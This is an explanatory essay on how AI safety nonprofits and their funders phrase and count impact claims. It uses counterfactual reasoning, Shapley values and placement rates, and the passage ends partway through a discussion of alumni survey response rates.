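# How AI safety organizations claim credit for policy, hiring and ideas

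## What an impact claim says and why organizations publish them

AI safety organizations, most of them nonprofits, try to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do, including catastrophes that affect whole societies. They train researchers, write reports, advise governments and campaign for laws. An *impact claim* is a published statement that an organization's work helped bring about some result, such as its graduates working in government, a policy document taking up its proposal, or a bill passing. Such claims appear in annual reports, recruitment pages and fundraising appeals.

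### The organizations and their funders

Training programs and fellowships bring new people into the field. One of the largest, MATS, pairs fellows with experienced mentors for twelve weeks of research. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations received in 2025. Roughly 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, a foundation to which Coefficient Giving recommends grants.

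Research institutes mainly produce analysis. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in London, ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and smaller donors. It also runs fellowships, so the categories overlap.

Policy think tanks write for officials and legislators. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) writes mostly for Washington, and says in its *Governance* that its money comes only from philanthropic organizations and individual donors. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025) records the largest grant on record here, $11.5 million over two years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025.

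Advocacy groups go further and campaign for or against particular bills. Former congressman Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. ARI takes no corporate money, and its *Advocacy with an Impact* lists Omidyar Network, Open Philanthropy and both founders among the group's supporters.

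Coefficient Giving, under its old name or its new one, has funded all four of these examples. It has also repeatedly funded the research institute Epoch AI, most recently with $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Some organizations depend on it less, such as the advocacy group Encode, which names the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Archewell Foundation among its backers. Still, a few grantmakers are the most important readers of impact claims.

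### Why they publish results

When a grant ends, the funder has to decide whether to give another. Coefficient Giving's *RFP on Effective Careers* is a 2026 call for proposals from groups that help people into many kinds of socially valuable careers. Its criteria include the applicant's track record, the applicant's theory of change (how its activities lead to the result it wants), and the funder's own forecast of impact. Coefficient Giving expected most of these grants to last one or two years and not to be renewable by default. Organizations that already held renewable grants would be reassessed on a regular schedule.

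In August 2026, Coefficient Giving announced about $13 million in grants to 28 organizations, chosen from 474 applications (*Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*). The most common grants went to career-advising and fellowship programs in countries such as Sweden, France and Israel, which the funder judged by how many high-impact career transitions they could produce per dollar. Under this kind of rule, counting more career changes can help a program win funding, and so can defining "high-impact" generously. Coefficient Giving also found that applicants differed widely in how they monitored their outcomes, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

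More money is available for work on AI specifically. Coefficient Giving has an open call for projects that build the field, including training and mentorship programs. When it closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January 2026, it expected its overall giving in that area to keep growing.

A large grantmaker can ask for any figures it wants in an application form, so it has less need for published impact claims. Smaller donors have little other information. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), a list of the year's achievements, ends with a request for donations, and GovAI's annual report includes donation links.

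Impact claims are also aimed at applicants. In the recruitment post *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS offers fellows a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, and states that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field. Someone choosing between a fellowship and a job offer can read the 80% as a forecast of their own prospects, whether or not the program caused it. Programs have many applicants (GovAI had 18,000 for its fellowships in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before), but they compete for the strongest ones.

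Impact claims are also aimed at policymakers. An organization that can point to earlier work on a law has a better case for a meeting about the next one. Encode mentions that it appeared beside Governor Pritzker at the signing of an Illinois AI law. The appearance is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show how the law came to pass.

Most of these motives encourage bigger claims, but a few encourage restraint. Officials who worked on a policy know roughly who did what, and some will dislike reading that outsiders wrote it. American tax law also limits how much an ordinary charity may lobby, while a group with ARI's tax status may lobby far more freely. This probably explains some of the difference in tone between a think tank's annual review and an advocacy group's list of victories.

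### Outputs, outcomes and the effect on risk

An *output* is something an organization produces, such as a report, course, meeting or press appearance. An *outcome* is a change outside the organization, such as a person hired, a policy text altered or a law passed. The final effect is a change in how likely or severe the harm from AI will be.

The final effect matters most, but nobody can observe it directly. If no catastrophe comes, the world looks the same whether an organization prevented one or none was on its way. A charity that hands out bed nets can compare malaria in villages with and without nets. AI safety organizations have no second world to compare with ours, and the harms they hope to prevent may be years away. People can also disagree about whether an effect is good or bad. A graduate who joins an AI company may make its models safer, help it build more powerful ones sooner,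 or do both.

So organizations report the earlier steps in the chain, which they can see. IAPS researchers produced an output when they catalogued evidence of AI chips being smuggled into China and recommended stronger export controls. IAPS also reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, incorporated its research on location verification, a way of checking where a chip is. If so, that is an outcome. The evidence gets weaker at each further step needed to reduce the risk: Congress would have to pass the bill, the checks would have to work against determined smugglers, and keeping those chips out of China would have to make disaster less likely.

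Published reports often stop at the first stage, outputs. The headline figures in LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, include more than 30 publications, growth in staff from 20 to 28, and 6,089 fellowship applications, up from 638 the year before. The publications are outputs, while the other two figures measure the organization's size and the demand for its program, not what changed outside the organization. GovAI is unusually clear about the distinction and lists its publications under the heading "Outputs". IAPS uses the terms more loosely, giving its researchers' co-authorship of international reports as an example of "research impact", though a co-authored report is still an output.

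There is still a decent argument for reporting outputs. Anyone can check them, and the organization controls them, so they are a fair test of whether it did the work its funders paid for. They become misleading when a reader mistakes them for outcomes.

A real outcome can also have little to do with catastrophe. ARI calls the TAKE IT DOWN Act the most significant federal AI safety law in the United States. The 2025 law prohibits publishing intimate images, including sexual deepfakes, without consent. This is a serious present harm and part of ARI's remit, but a donor mainly worried about loss of control over AI systems would have to value the law differently.

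### The parts of a claim

A complete impact claim has five parts: the outcome, the verb that links the organization to it, a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, the share of credit claimed, and the evidence. Authors often leave some out.

One of ARI's claims has all five. In 2025 Congress came close to adopting a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The outcome is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to strike the provision. The verb is "led", which ARI uses to describe its role in the campaign against the ban. ARI adds that the ban "likely would have passed without the work of ARI and other advocacy organizations". This is a statement about the *counterfactual*, what would have happened if an organization had not acted. An organization's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between the counterfactual and what did happen.

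In the same sentence, ARI credits itself and other groups jointly without specifying each group's share. People often use *attribution* and *contribution* interchangeably, but they have different meanings. *Attribution* means assigning an outcome, or a definite share of it, to a particular actor. *Contribution* means only that the actor was one of the causes, not that it was necessary or responsible for a particular share. ARI's sentence attributes the result to the organizations as a group, although further down the page the result is described as "ARI's win".

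As evidence, ARI lists original research, more than 25,000 signatures and a letter from 260 state lawmakers. These outputs make it quite believable that ARI worked hard and that opponents of the ban were well organized. They are much weaker evidence of how senators would have voted without the campaign, and the counterfactual claim depends on that.

IAPS's claim about America's AI Action Plan, a White House strategy published in 2025, is closer to the usual form. IAPS says it "contributed to" the plan, and that provisions on location verification and research priorities reflected its recommendations. The claim includes an outcome, a verb and some evidence, which is the resemblance between two texts. IAPS doesn't say what the plan would have contained without its work, or how much of the credit belongs to it. A casual reader will probably assume that the provisions would otherwise have been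 missing.

### From "engaged with" to "would not have happened without us"

The verb does most of the work in an impact claim. Suppose that an imaginary Larch Institute has worked on an equally imaginary state law that makes AI companies report serious accidents. Its staff could describe the same work in any of these ways:

| Verb | The sentence | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with | The Larch Institute engaged with state lawmakers on accident reporting. | Staff met or wrote to lawmakers. Nobody need have listened. |
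| Informed | The Larch Institute's research informed the accident-reporting law. | Somebody who worked on the law took the research into account. The text might have come out the same. |
| Contributed to | The Larch Institute contributed to the accident-reporting law. | The institute's work was one of the causes of the law or of its wording. It may have been a minor one. |
| Helped pass | The Larch Institute helped pass the accident-reporting law. | The institute's work pushed the bill toward passage, beyond any effect on its wording. |
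| Led | The Larch Institute led the campaign for the accident-reporting law. | The institute directed or organized the campaign, and its partners would say so too. |
| Would not have happened without | The accident-reporting law would not have passed without the Larch Institute. | Had the institute done nothing, and everyone else responded as they would have, the bill would have failed. |

"Led" fits awkwardly in this order because it describes a role. A group can lead a campaign for a bill that was going to pass anyway, while someone who led nothing might decide the outcome with a single well-timed memo. The last sentence is the strongest of the six, but an organization can use it without claiming sole credit. Several organizations can each say it truthfully of the same law, so such claims can't simply be added together.

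A weaker verb is easier to justify but not always easier to check. Someone can check a claim that an organization "engaged with" an official against a calendar, but a claim that it "informed" the official is nearly impossible to refute because it concerns the official's thinking.

Organizations make claims across this whole range. GovAI mostly makes the weakest kind, such as that its researchers "engaged with policymakers" on export promotion and labor data. It also reports that Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. That statement contains no causal verb, but it is better evidence of influence than most statements that do, because his role in the drafting is a matter of record.

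ARI's claims about its role in the TAKE IT DOWN Act get stronger over the course of its account. ARI first says it "helped bring together" a coalition of more than two dozen groups, then that it "helped elevate" the need for protection, and finally that its advocacy "ensured" that the bill passed both chambers with strong bipartisan support. "Ensured" means that the advocacy was enough to secure passage, which is different from saying that passage depended on it. The signatures, phone calls and legal memo that ARI describes support "helped" but not "ensured".

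Encode distinguishes more carefully between levels of involvement, at least for state laws. It says it "helped pass" AI safety laws in Illinois and New York, but "formally sponsored and helped pass" California's SB 53. In California, an outside group that is a source of a bill can go on record as its *sponsor*, while a legislator remains its author. A reader can therefore look up whether Encode sponsored SB 53.

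Other verbs leave the strength of a claim unclear. Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit, gives a percentage in its *Impact Report 2025* for the government AI guidelines it has shaped, and a footnote explains that the figure covers guidelines it "co-written or influenced". Co-writing a document is a much stronger claim than influencing one. Some claims have no verb. On its *Alumni outcomes* page, the fellowship program ERA lists 27 former fellows beside the names of organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute and RAND. The heading and layout suggest that ERA got them these positions, though ERA does not state this there.

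### Careers, ideas and laws

Most of the outcomes that AI safety organizations claim fall into three groups, the first of which is careers. A *placement* is a job taken by a former participant that the organization counts as a success. GovAI, for example, reports that about 60% of its alumni have settled into longer-term AI governance roles a year after their fellowship. Confirming that someone has a job is usually easy, but it is harder to establish whether they would have found it without the program. The strongest statements on that tend to come from participants; one former ERA fellow thinks it highly likely that they would not hold their current position without the fellowship. A program may also claim *acceleration*, meaning that it made something happen sooner than it otherwise would have. MATS says that it has "accelerated" 446 fellows.

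Claims about ideas in policy documents, like the one IAPS makes about the AI Action Plan, are based on a similarity between what an organization recommended and what a government later wrote. The link is hard to establish because two groups can recommend the same thing and officials can think of it themselves. With legislation, the third kind, the outcome is a public vote or a signature, and there is rarely any doubt that the organization took part. But a bill that passes has many backers. Both ARI and Encode list the TAKE IT DOWN Act among their successes, and ARI's coalition for it had more than two dozen members.

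## Counterfactual impact, shared credit and double counting

ARI and Encode may both be right to list the TAKE IT DOWN Act among their successes, but a donor who supports both groups has helped bring about only one law. *Double counting* means adding up several organizations' claims to the same outcome as if they were separate outcomes. Whether a reader can add two claims depends on what each measures.

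### What counterfactual impact measures

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without it. A common mistake in estimating the second value is to remove one organization and assume that everyone else would still have done exactly what they did. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* (2018), a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time), points out that the second value depends on what the others would have done if the organization had stayed out.

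In the post's example, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays $1 million for bed nets, and Britain's aid department would have paid $500,000 for nets if AMF had not. AMF's impact is $1 million, less the $500,000 it displaced, plus the value of whatever the department did with the money it saved. Sempere supposes that the department's other project was half as valuable, which brings AMF's impact to $750,000. Someone who assumes that the department would have acted the same way regardless will credit AMF with the full $1 million. An organization can also attract money. If AMF's commitment instead leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that would otherwise have gone to something half as useful, AMF's impact is $1.2 million, more than it spent.

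A think tank that takes up a bill may attract other groups to it, or may lead a group that was about to work on the bill to choose another topic. In the second case, the think tank's effect on the bill could be close to zero, and most of its impact would lie in what the other group did instead.

Even with a proper comparison, an organization can make several kinds of difference. We can suppose that the imaginary Larch Institute's accident-reporting law is worth 100 units of benefit, and that each year of delay would have reduced that benefit by 10 units.

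The simplest kind is necessity. Without the institute the bill would have failed, so the impact is the full 100.

More often an organization only raises the probability of success. If the institute moved the bill's chances from 50% to 60%, its expected impact was the law's value of 100 units multiplied by the added 10% chance, or 10 units. Even a tiny added chance can have a large expected impact when the stakes are large. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considers an American voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. With two hundred million Americans affected, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit per American, less the burden of voting. But nobody can observe an added chance, because the bill either passes or fails, and both results are compatible with a 50% chance or a 60%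 one.

If the institute only accelerated a law that would otherwise have passed two years later, its impact is 20. The right figure depends heavily on what happens in those two years. An accident-reporting law has more impact if it passes just before a run of serious accidents than if it passes in a quiet period.

The last kind is a better version of the same outcome. If legislators would have passed a weaker bill worth 70 anyway, the institute's impact is 30. Impact can also be negative. A group that wins a weak law, and so removes the pressure on legislators to pass a strong one, has made things worse by this measure, even though it truthfully says it helped pass a law.

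"Helped pass" could describe any of these scenarios. Using the numbers above, the organization's impact could be anywhere from 10 to 100, or negative.

### When the claims add up to 200, or to zero

Suppose the Larch Institute has a partner, the equally imaginary Alder Fund. Larch drafted a bill and Alder won over the undecided legislators. The bill would have failed if either group had not done its part. If the law is worth 100, each group can accurately claim a counterfactual impact of 100, so their claims add up to 200.

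If Larch and Alder had instead each run a complete campaign, and either campaign would have been enough, the law would still have passed if only one of them had campaigned. Each group would therefore have a counterfactual impact of zero, although the law would not have passed without any campaigning. This is *overdetermination*, in which more causes are present than the outcome needs, so removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome.

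In Parfit's example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether the victim dies, so if acts are judged only by their individual effects, neither did anything wrong. Parfit thought this absurd and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, or worth doing because it belongs to a set that together does good. Sempere gives a similar case from AI, in which ten people each reproduce GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. If the first release does all the damage, each of the ten can truthfully say that the damage would have happened anyway.

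*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), an article in the journal *Utilitas*, recounts Ben Eggleston's objection to Parfit's solution. Eggleston objects that Parfit seems committed to the view that merely taking part can matter morally, which fits badly with his other views about joint action. Impact claims face the same difficulty. If belonging to a successful group were enough to earn credit, everyone who signed a successful joint letter would earn some, including those whose signatures made no difference.

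Dividing each group's counterfactual impact by the number of groups fixes the total when the law needs both Larch and Alder, because each is then credited with half of 100, or 50. Sempere points out that this fails when either group would have sufficed, because each group's counterfactual impact is then zero, and dividing it by two still gives zero.

The zeros also depend on hindsight. Before the campaigns began, nobody knew that both would succeed. Suppose each had an 80% chance of being enough to pass the law, independently of the other. The law then had a 96% chance with both campaigns and an 80% chance with only one, so each group added 16 units in expectation, as insurance against the other's failure. A funder could reasonably have paid for both campaigns even though one turned out to be unnecessary.

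### One organization and a whole coalition

In both stories, the law would have failed if neither Larch nor Alder had been involved. Their joint counterfactual impact is therefore 100 in both, even though their individual impacts are 100 each in one story and zero each in the other.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes an imaginary donor, Victoria, who gives $1 million to effective animal charities. She would not have given the money without hearing about effective altruism from one organization, and would not have found those charities without a second. Victoria and the two organizations can each claim an impact of $1 million, but their combined impact is also $1 million. The post extends this reasoning to policy campaigns, where several groups may each have been necessary.

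ARI's statement about the ban on state AI laws is a claim about what would have happened without a coalition. It could be true whether ARI was indispensable or the other groups would have achieved the same result without it.

A claim that a coalition made the difference also stays true when idle members join. Parfit's example adds Fred Astaire to the two shooters. If all three had acted differently, the victim would have lived, but nobody would say that Astaire was part of the group that did the killing. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members, had they all acted differently, would have changed the result. Here, that group is the two shooters.

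Sometimes there is no single smallest group. In another of Parfit's cases, trapped miners need four people to stand on a platform that works a lift, and five people stand on it. One could leave without harm, but if any two left, the miners would drown. That makes ten pairs with an equal claim to be the group that mattered. Similarly, when a policy coalition has a few more members than it needed, they can show that the coalition mattered but have no way to say which of them did.

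### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time. Credit each with whatever the total gains at the moment it joins, then average that figure over every order in which they could have joined. The result is the contributor's *Shapley value*. In symbols, the share of contributor *i* is

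$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* contributors, and *S* is any group that excludes *i*. The function *v* gives the value each group would have produced on its own, so the term in square brackets is what *i* adds to *S*. The fraction is the proportion of possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

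With two contributors there are only two orders. If the law needed both Larch and Alder to pass, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 50. If either campaign would have been enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 50. The shares always sum to 100. But each group's counterfactual impact is 100 in the first case and zero in the second, so a reader who sees only the shares cannot tell whether the law depended on both groups or would have passed with only one.

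*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) describes a shortcut for dividing credit between two contributors. Each keeps what it could have achieved alone, and they split equally whatever they gained by working together. In the case of AMF and the Gates Foundation, AMF alone would have produced $1 million of benefit, and Gates alone the equivalent of $200,000. Together they produced $1.4 million. The gain from cooperation is $200,000, so AMF gets $1.1 million and Gates $300,000. Their counterfactual impacts were $1.2 million and $400,000, which add up to $200,000 more than the total.

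Laws usually involve contributors of different kinds. Suppose an accident-reporting law needs one particular legislator to carry it and at least one advocacy group to organize support, and two groups, Larch and Alder, would do that job equally well. The three contributors can arrive in six orders. In four of them, the legislator's arrival makes the law possible. In the other two, she arrives first, and the law becomes possible when the next group arrives, which is Larch in one order and Alder in the other. The legislator's share of the credit is therefore 4/6, or 66.7 out of 100, and each group's is 1/6, or 16.7.

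The counterfactual impacts are 100 for the legislator and zero for each group, even though there would have been no law without at least one of the groups. These impacts also happen to add up to 100, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that the credit has been divided sensibly.

Sempere (2019) does the same calculation for hiring. If an organization creates a job and two equally good applicants would otherwise be idle, the organization gets 66.7% of the credit for the work and each applicant gets 16.7%, including the one who isn't hired. With three applicants, the organization's share rises to 75% and each applicant's falls to 8.3%. In general, if *n* interchangeable groups or applicants are available, the indispensable party gets *n*/(*n*+1) of the credit and the others split the rest.

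The table shows what happens to the law when the list of contributors changes. The last row adds a governor, whose signature the law also needs.

| Contributors counted | Legislator | Governor | Each advocacy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator and one group | 50 | – | 50 |
| Legislator and two interchangeable groups | 66.7 | – | 16.7 |
| Legislator and three interchangeable groups | 75 | – | 8.3 |
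| Legislator, governor and two interchangeable groups | 41.7 | 41.7 | 8.3 |

When a third group is added, Larch's share falls by half, from 16.7 to 8.3, although Larch has done the same work. This can be defended on the grounds that Larch mattered less with more substitutes around. The governor's effect is harder to defend. Her signature was always required, but she is part of the background in the second line and a contributor in the last. That choice alone halves Larch's share.

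In Sempere's (2019) invented example of a vaccination campaign in India, a charity's Shapley value depends on how many contributors the government counts as. A state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity that sends out reminders raises the number to 3.5 million. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them essential, the charity's value drops to about 45,000. The cost per vaccination credited to the charity rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although the campaign and its results are the same.

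Contributors can increase their share of the credit by regrouping themselves. Sempere (2020) says that Shapley values give them a reason to split up, which is right when the result needs all of them. If Larch and Alder are both needed to pass a law, each gets half the credit, but if Larch splits into two offices that are both essential, those offices together get two thirds. Merging can increase their share when groups are interchangeable. If a legislator needs only one of two groups, the groups together get a third of the credit, but they would get half if they merged. An organization can't use the mathematics to settle how contributors should be grouped, because the calculation starts from a list of contributors that someone has already drawn up.

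### What the calculation has to know

Filling in the function *v* is usually a bigger problem than choosing the list. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, explain why with an example of a heavy rock that two farmers can move but one can't. If each farmer is credited with what they added on arrival, the second gets all the credit. A landowner who saw only the first farmer's result might wrongly conclude that farmers can't move rocks, and hire no one. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, and it's easy to compute here because everyone knows that moving the rock takes two farmers.

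Côté and Steuwer call benefits of this kind "lumpy", meaning that spending more may achieve nothing for a long time and then everything at once. Their main examples are harmful customs that persist because everyone expects everyone else to conform. Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. A charity that persuades people to abandon such a custom has little to show for its early work, and its past results are a bad guide to what the next dollar will do. The Shapley value can in principle account for this lumpiness, but calculating it requires knowing the output of every group of contributors that could have formed, and nobody knows beforehand how many people it takes to reach the tipping point.

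Legislation is also lumpy, since a bill that falls one vote short changes no law. Unlike with footbinding, the threshold is known, but nobody knows how many votes each advocacy group added, alone or in combination. A coalition of 24 groups, slightly smaller than the one ARI describes for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, contains 16,777,216 possible sub-coalitions, counting the empty one. Computing exact Shapley values would require judging whether the law would have passed with each of them. Treating many of the groups as interchangeable makes the calculation manageable, but it assumes that those groups contributed equally, when their relative contributions are what a reader of their claims would like to know.

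Côté and Steuwer suggest that even unreliable estimates may reliably favor some programs over others. That seems right for large differences. If a bill had one full-time campaign behind it and twenty groups that only lent their logos, a rough calculation will show the campaign well ahead under almost any assumptions, but it won't show whether the campaign deserves 40% of the credit or 25%.

### Whether credit has to add up to 100%

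Many people find it obvious that something has gone wrong when two organizations claim 200% of a law between them. *Shapley values an introductory example*, another forum post, recommends Shapley values largely because they add up to what the team achieved and so help people avoid double counting. Set out step by step, the case for a limit of 100% goes like this:

1. The law has a single value, 100, however many groups worked on it.
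2. Each group's impact is a part of that value.
3. The parts of something add up to the whole.

The impacts must therefore add up to 100. The dispute is about the second premise, since the first is reasonable if everybody values the law in the same way, and the third is arithmetic.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* rejects it. Larch's impact of 100 is the difference between the actual world and one without Larch, and Alder's is the difference between the actual world and one without Alder. Neither figure is a share of the law's value. The mistake is to add the two figures and treat the sum as the difference between the actual world and one without either group. Likewise, each zero in the overdetermined case is correct, but their sum is misleading.

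The more practical argument for the limit is about money. Suppose a donor values the law at $100,000, and passing it takes both groups, each spending $60,000. Larch and Alder each report a benefit of $100,000 for $60,000, so both look like good investments, but a donor who funded both would have spent $120,000 on a law they value at $100,000.

A defender of counterfactuals can answer that the donor has compared the wrong scenarios. Someone deciding whether to fund both groups should consider their combined impact, and spending $120,000 to produce $100,000 of value is a bad deal. Someone deciding whether to fund Alder after Larch has already spent its money should consider Alder alone, where $60,000 produces the whole $100,000. Counterfactual reasoning leads to the right decision in each case. Under the Shapley value, each group gets credit for $50,000 at a cost of $60,000, which matches the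 first answer but would lead the second donor to turn down a good grant.

So credit claims that sum to more than 100% can all be true, and each can suit the decision of the person who makes it. But this defense is weaker when the figures are published. A donor who reads two annual reports may not know that both describe the same law, or that each group's work would have been useless without the other's. A funder that totals its grantees' achievements is adding figures that, under this defense, should not be added. An organization can prevent these mistakes fairly easily by naming the other groups whose work its result depended on. If it reports "100" without naming them, readers lack the information they need to interpret the number.

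Nolan (2023), in *Charitable Matching and Moral Credit*, takes the generous way of counting to an extreme. In the paper's example, 101 donors to a charity called the Charity Multiplier each give $100 and promise to match all the others. Every donor can then take credit for $100 given and $10,000 matched, though the charity has received only $10,100 in total. Nolan thinks this is plainly too much credit to get from an administrative arrangement. Counterfactual reasoning supports that view if the donors would all have given anyway, since each one's effect is then only $100. But if any one donor's withdrawal would have collapsed the whole scheme, each donor made a difference of $10,100. That figure sounds absurd as a measure of merit, but it is the right one for a donor deciding whether to drop out.

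### Choosing what to do and deciding whom to reward

Much of the argument over credit comes from using one number to answer two questions. An organization choosing its next project wants to know what will change if it acts. A funder, prize committee or historian may want to know who deserves recognition for a past outcome.

Parfit makes a very strong case against dividing credit into shares. In one of his rescue missions, four people are enough to save a hundred miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. Dividing the credit equally among five rescuers gives each 20 lives, which is more than 10, so a rescuer who cared about credit would join. The ten others would then die needlessly. In a second mission, saving the hundred miners takes all four rescuers, but one of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere. An equal share of the credit is only 25 lives,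 so a rescuer who cared about credit would leave, and the hundred miners would die. Counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer in both cases. Parfit accepted that each of the four rescuers in the second mission saves a hundred lives, with the help of the others.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a newsletter essay, treats the matter as settled and says the philosopher Leif Wenar got it wrong. Wenar had asked whether someone who donates a bed net deserves all the credit for saving a child, when the inventors of the nets and the child's mother also played a part. A reader commented that Wenar was asking who should get credit, while Parfit was explaining how to decide what to do. The reader seems to be right, because Parfit's cases show that dividing credit is a bad way to decide what to do, but not how to divide a prize.

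Counterfactual reasoning can also mislead when several people are deciding at once. Sempere (2019) quotes an example by Rohin Shah in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. If both give to project P, the world gains 15 units. If they fund two other projects separately, the world gains 10 units from each, or 20 in total. Each can claim an impact of 15 when both give to P, but only 10 for funding a separate project. If both donors try to maximize the impact they can claim, they will therefore choose P, and the world will gain 5 fewer units.

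Whether this counts against counterfactuals depends on whether Bob's mind is made up. If he has already sent the money to P, Alice should add hers, because his $1,000 will otherwise be wasted and her choice is between 15 and 10. If a phone call would persuade him, Alice has a third option, worth 20. The discussion under *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* ended close to agreement on this. A perfect counterfactual calculation would include the phone call, but the calculations organizations make often don't.

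Policy groups face a harder version, in which too few or too many of them may take up the same bill. Suppose that three groups could each run a campaign costing 20 units, that each campaign has an independent 50% chance of securing a law worth 100, and that more than one success adds nothing. A group that expects the other two to go ahead would raise the chance of success from 75% to 87.5%. That gain is worth 12.5 units, less than the campaign's cost, so the group stays out. If all three reason this way, nobody campaigns. Using Shapley values leads to the opposite error. With three campaigns the expected benefit is 87.5, so each group's share is about 29, more than the cost of 20. All three go ahead, for a net gain of 27.5. The best plan is for two of them to campaign, which gains 35. Neither rule leads to that plan, but the groups would probably reach it by talking to each other.

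Rewarding organizations only for their counterfactual impact, measured after the event, works badly. If Larch and Alder each ran a campaign that was enough to pass the law on its own, a funder using this rule would pay neither, and next time each might wait for the other to go first. If the law needed both campaigns, the funder would owe them a total of 200 for a law worth 100. Shapley values avoid both problems and don't depend on who arrived last.

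Shapley values also have faults as a measure of merit. Sempere (2020) imagines a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who provides all the money and work. In another version, Pamela hears about it and calls Anna, and they each provide half. If the project depended on the call, Peter and Pamela have the same Shapley value, though most people would want to reward Pamela more. Sempere concludes that no rule for dividing credit can have every desirable property, so somebody has to choose which to give up. A funder that cares about effort will need to assess it directly.

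Nolan suggests that we readily take credit for good things we influenced others to do, but seldom reduce the credit for our own good deeds because others influenced us. Policy groups can easily make this mistake. A think tank that briefed a legislator will count the legislator's amendment among its results, but it's less likely to deduct credit for the funder who proposed the project or the academic whose idea it passed on.

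*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (Manheim, 2023) opens by quoting William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, who wrote that "what matters is not who does good but whether good is done". That is surely right for the next decision, but the past still matters as evidence. A funder considering whether to renew Larch's grant can learn from the last campaign whether its staff draft good bills and whether legislators return their calls. Larch's counterfactual impact in that campaign is much less useful evidence, since it was zero only because of Alder. If Alder has since closed, Larch may be the only group left that can run the next campaign, and the same work could be worth the full 100.

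## Counting alumni in laboratories, research groups and governments

The Larch Institute and the Alder Fund can agree that there is only one law, however they divide the credit for it, but careers are harder to count. A program's *placement rate* is the share of its alumni who have taken jobs it counts as successes. Before publishing a placement rate, a program has to decide who counts as an alumnus, which jobs count as successes and when to measure the rate.

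### Choosing the alumni, the jobs and the date

GovAI's participants in 2025 were three-month fellows, 15 research scholars on one-year visits, and 16 people who completed a part-time remote course on AI policy. Its placement rate of about 60% covers only the fellowship. Including the course would probably change the rate, because some people take a part-time course without planning to change jobs.

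GovAI gives two figures for the number of people in its 2025 fellowship. Executive director Ben Garfinkel writes that 74 people took part, while the figure in the annual report's section on talent development is 81. Both passages describe the same three-month program, and GovAI doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure fits better with GovAI's other numbers. GovAI describes it as a 125% increase on 2024, which would mean 36 fellows that year, and describes its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%.

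The 60% isn't a share of either number, because GovAI measures alumni a year after their fellowship, and none of the 2025 fellows had been out for a year when it wrote the report at the start of 2026. The rate must describe earlier, smaller groups. GovAI doesn't give their size or say how many of their members it could trace.

GovAI counts only longer-term roles in AI governance. It does not count alumni in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety work outside governance. A fellow who left for a permanent job making AI models safer would lower GovAI's rate but raise the rate at MATS.

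A program can also hire its own alumni. GovAI gave longer-term positions to three of its former research scholars in 2025. Such jobs are weaker evidence of demand for the program's graduates than jobs with outside employers.

The Horizon Fellowship finds its fellows temporary positions in American federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. A fellow's position in Congress during the fellowship is closer to an output than an outcome, because it shows that the program is running as planned. The outcome is whether the fellow still works in government after the fellowship ends. Similarly, GovAI lends some of its current scholars to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

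The date of a count can affect the result as much as the definition of safety work. MATS followed up 36 fellows from an extension phase in spring 2024 and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. MATS could have reported 61%, or 83% by including both groups. A later count might have found more people in full-time safety jobs, or fewer if some had quit.

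### When half the alumni don't answer

Most programs learn about their alumni by sending them a survey, and many alumni don't reply. In September 2024 MATS published results from a survey of alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It had 72 respondents, a response rate of 46%, which implies a total of about 157 alumni.

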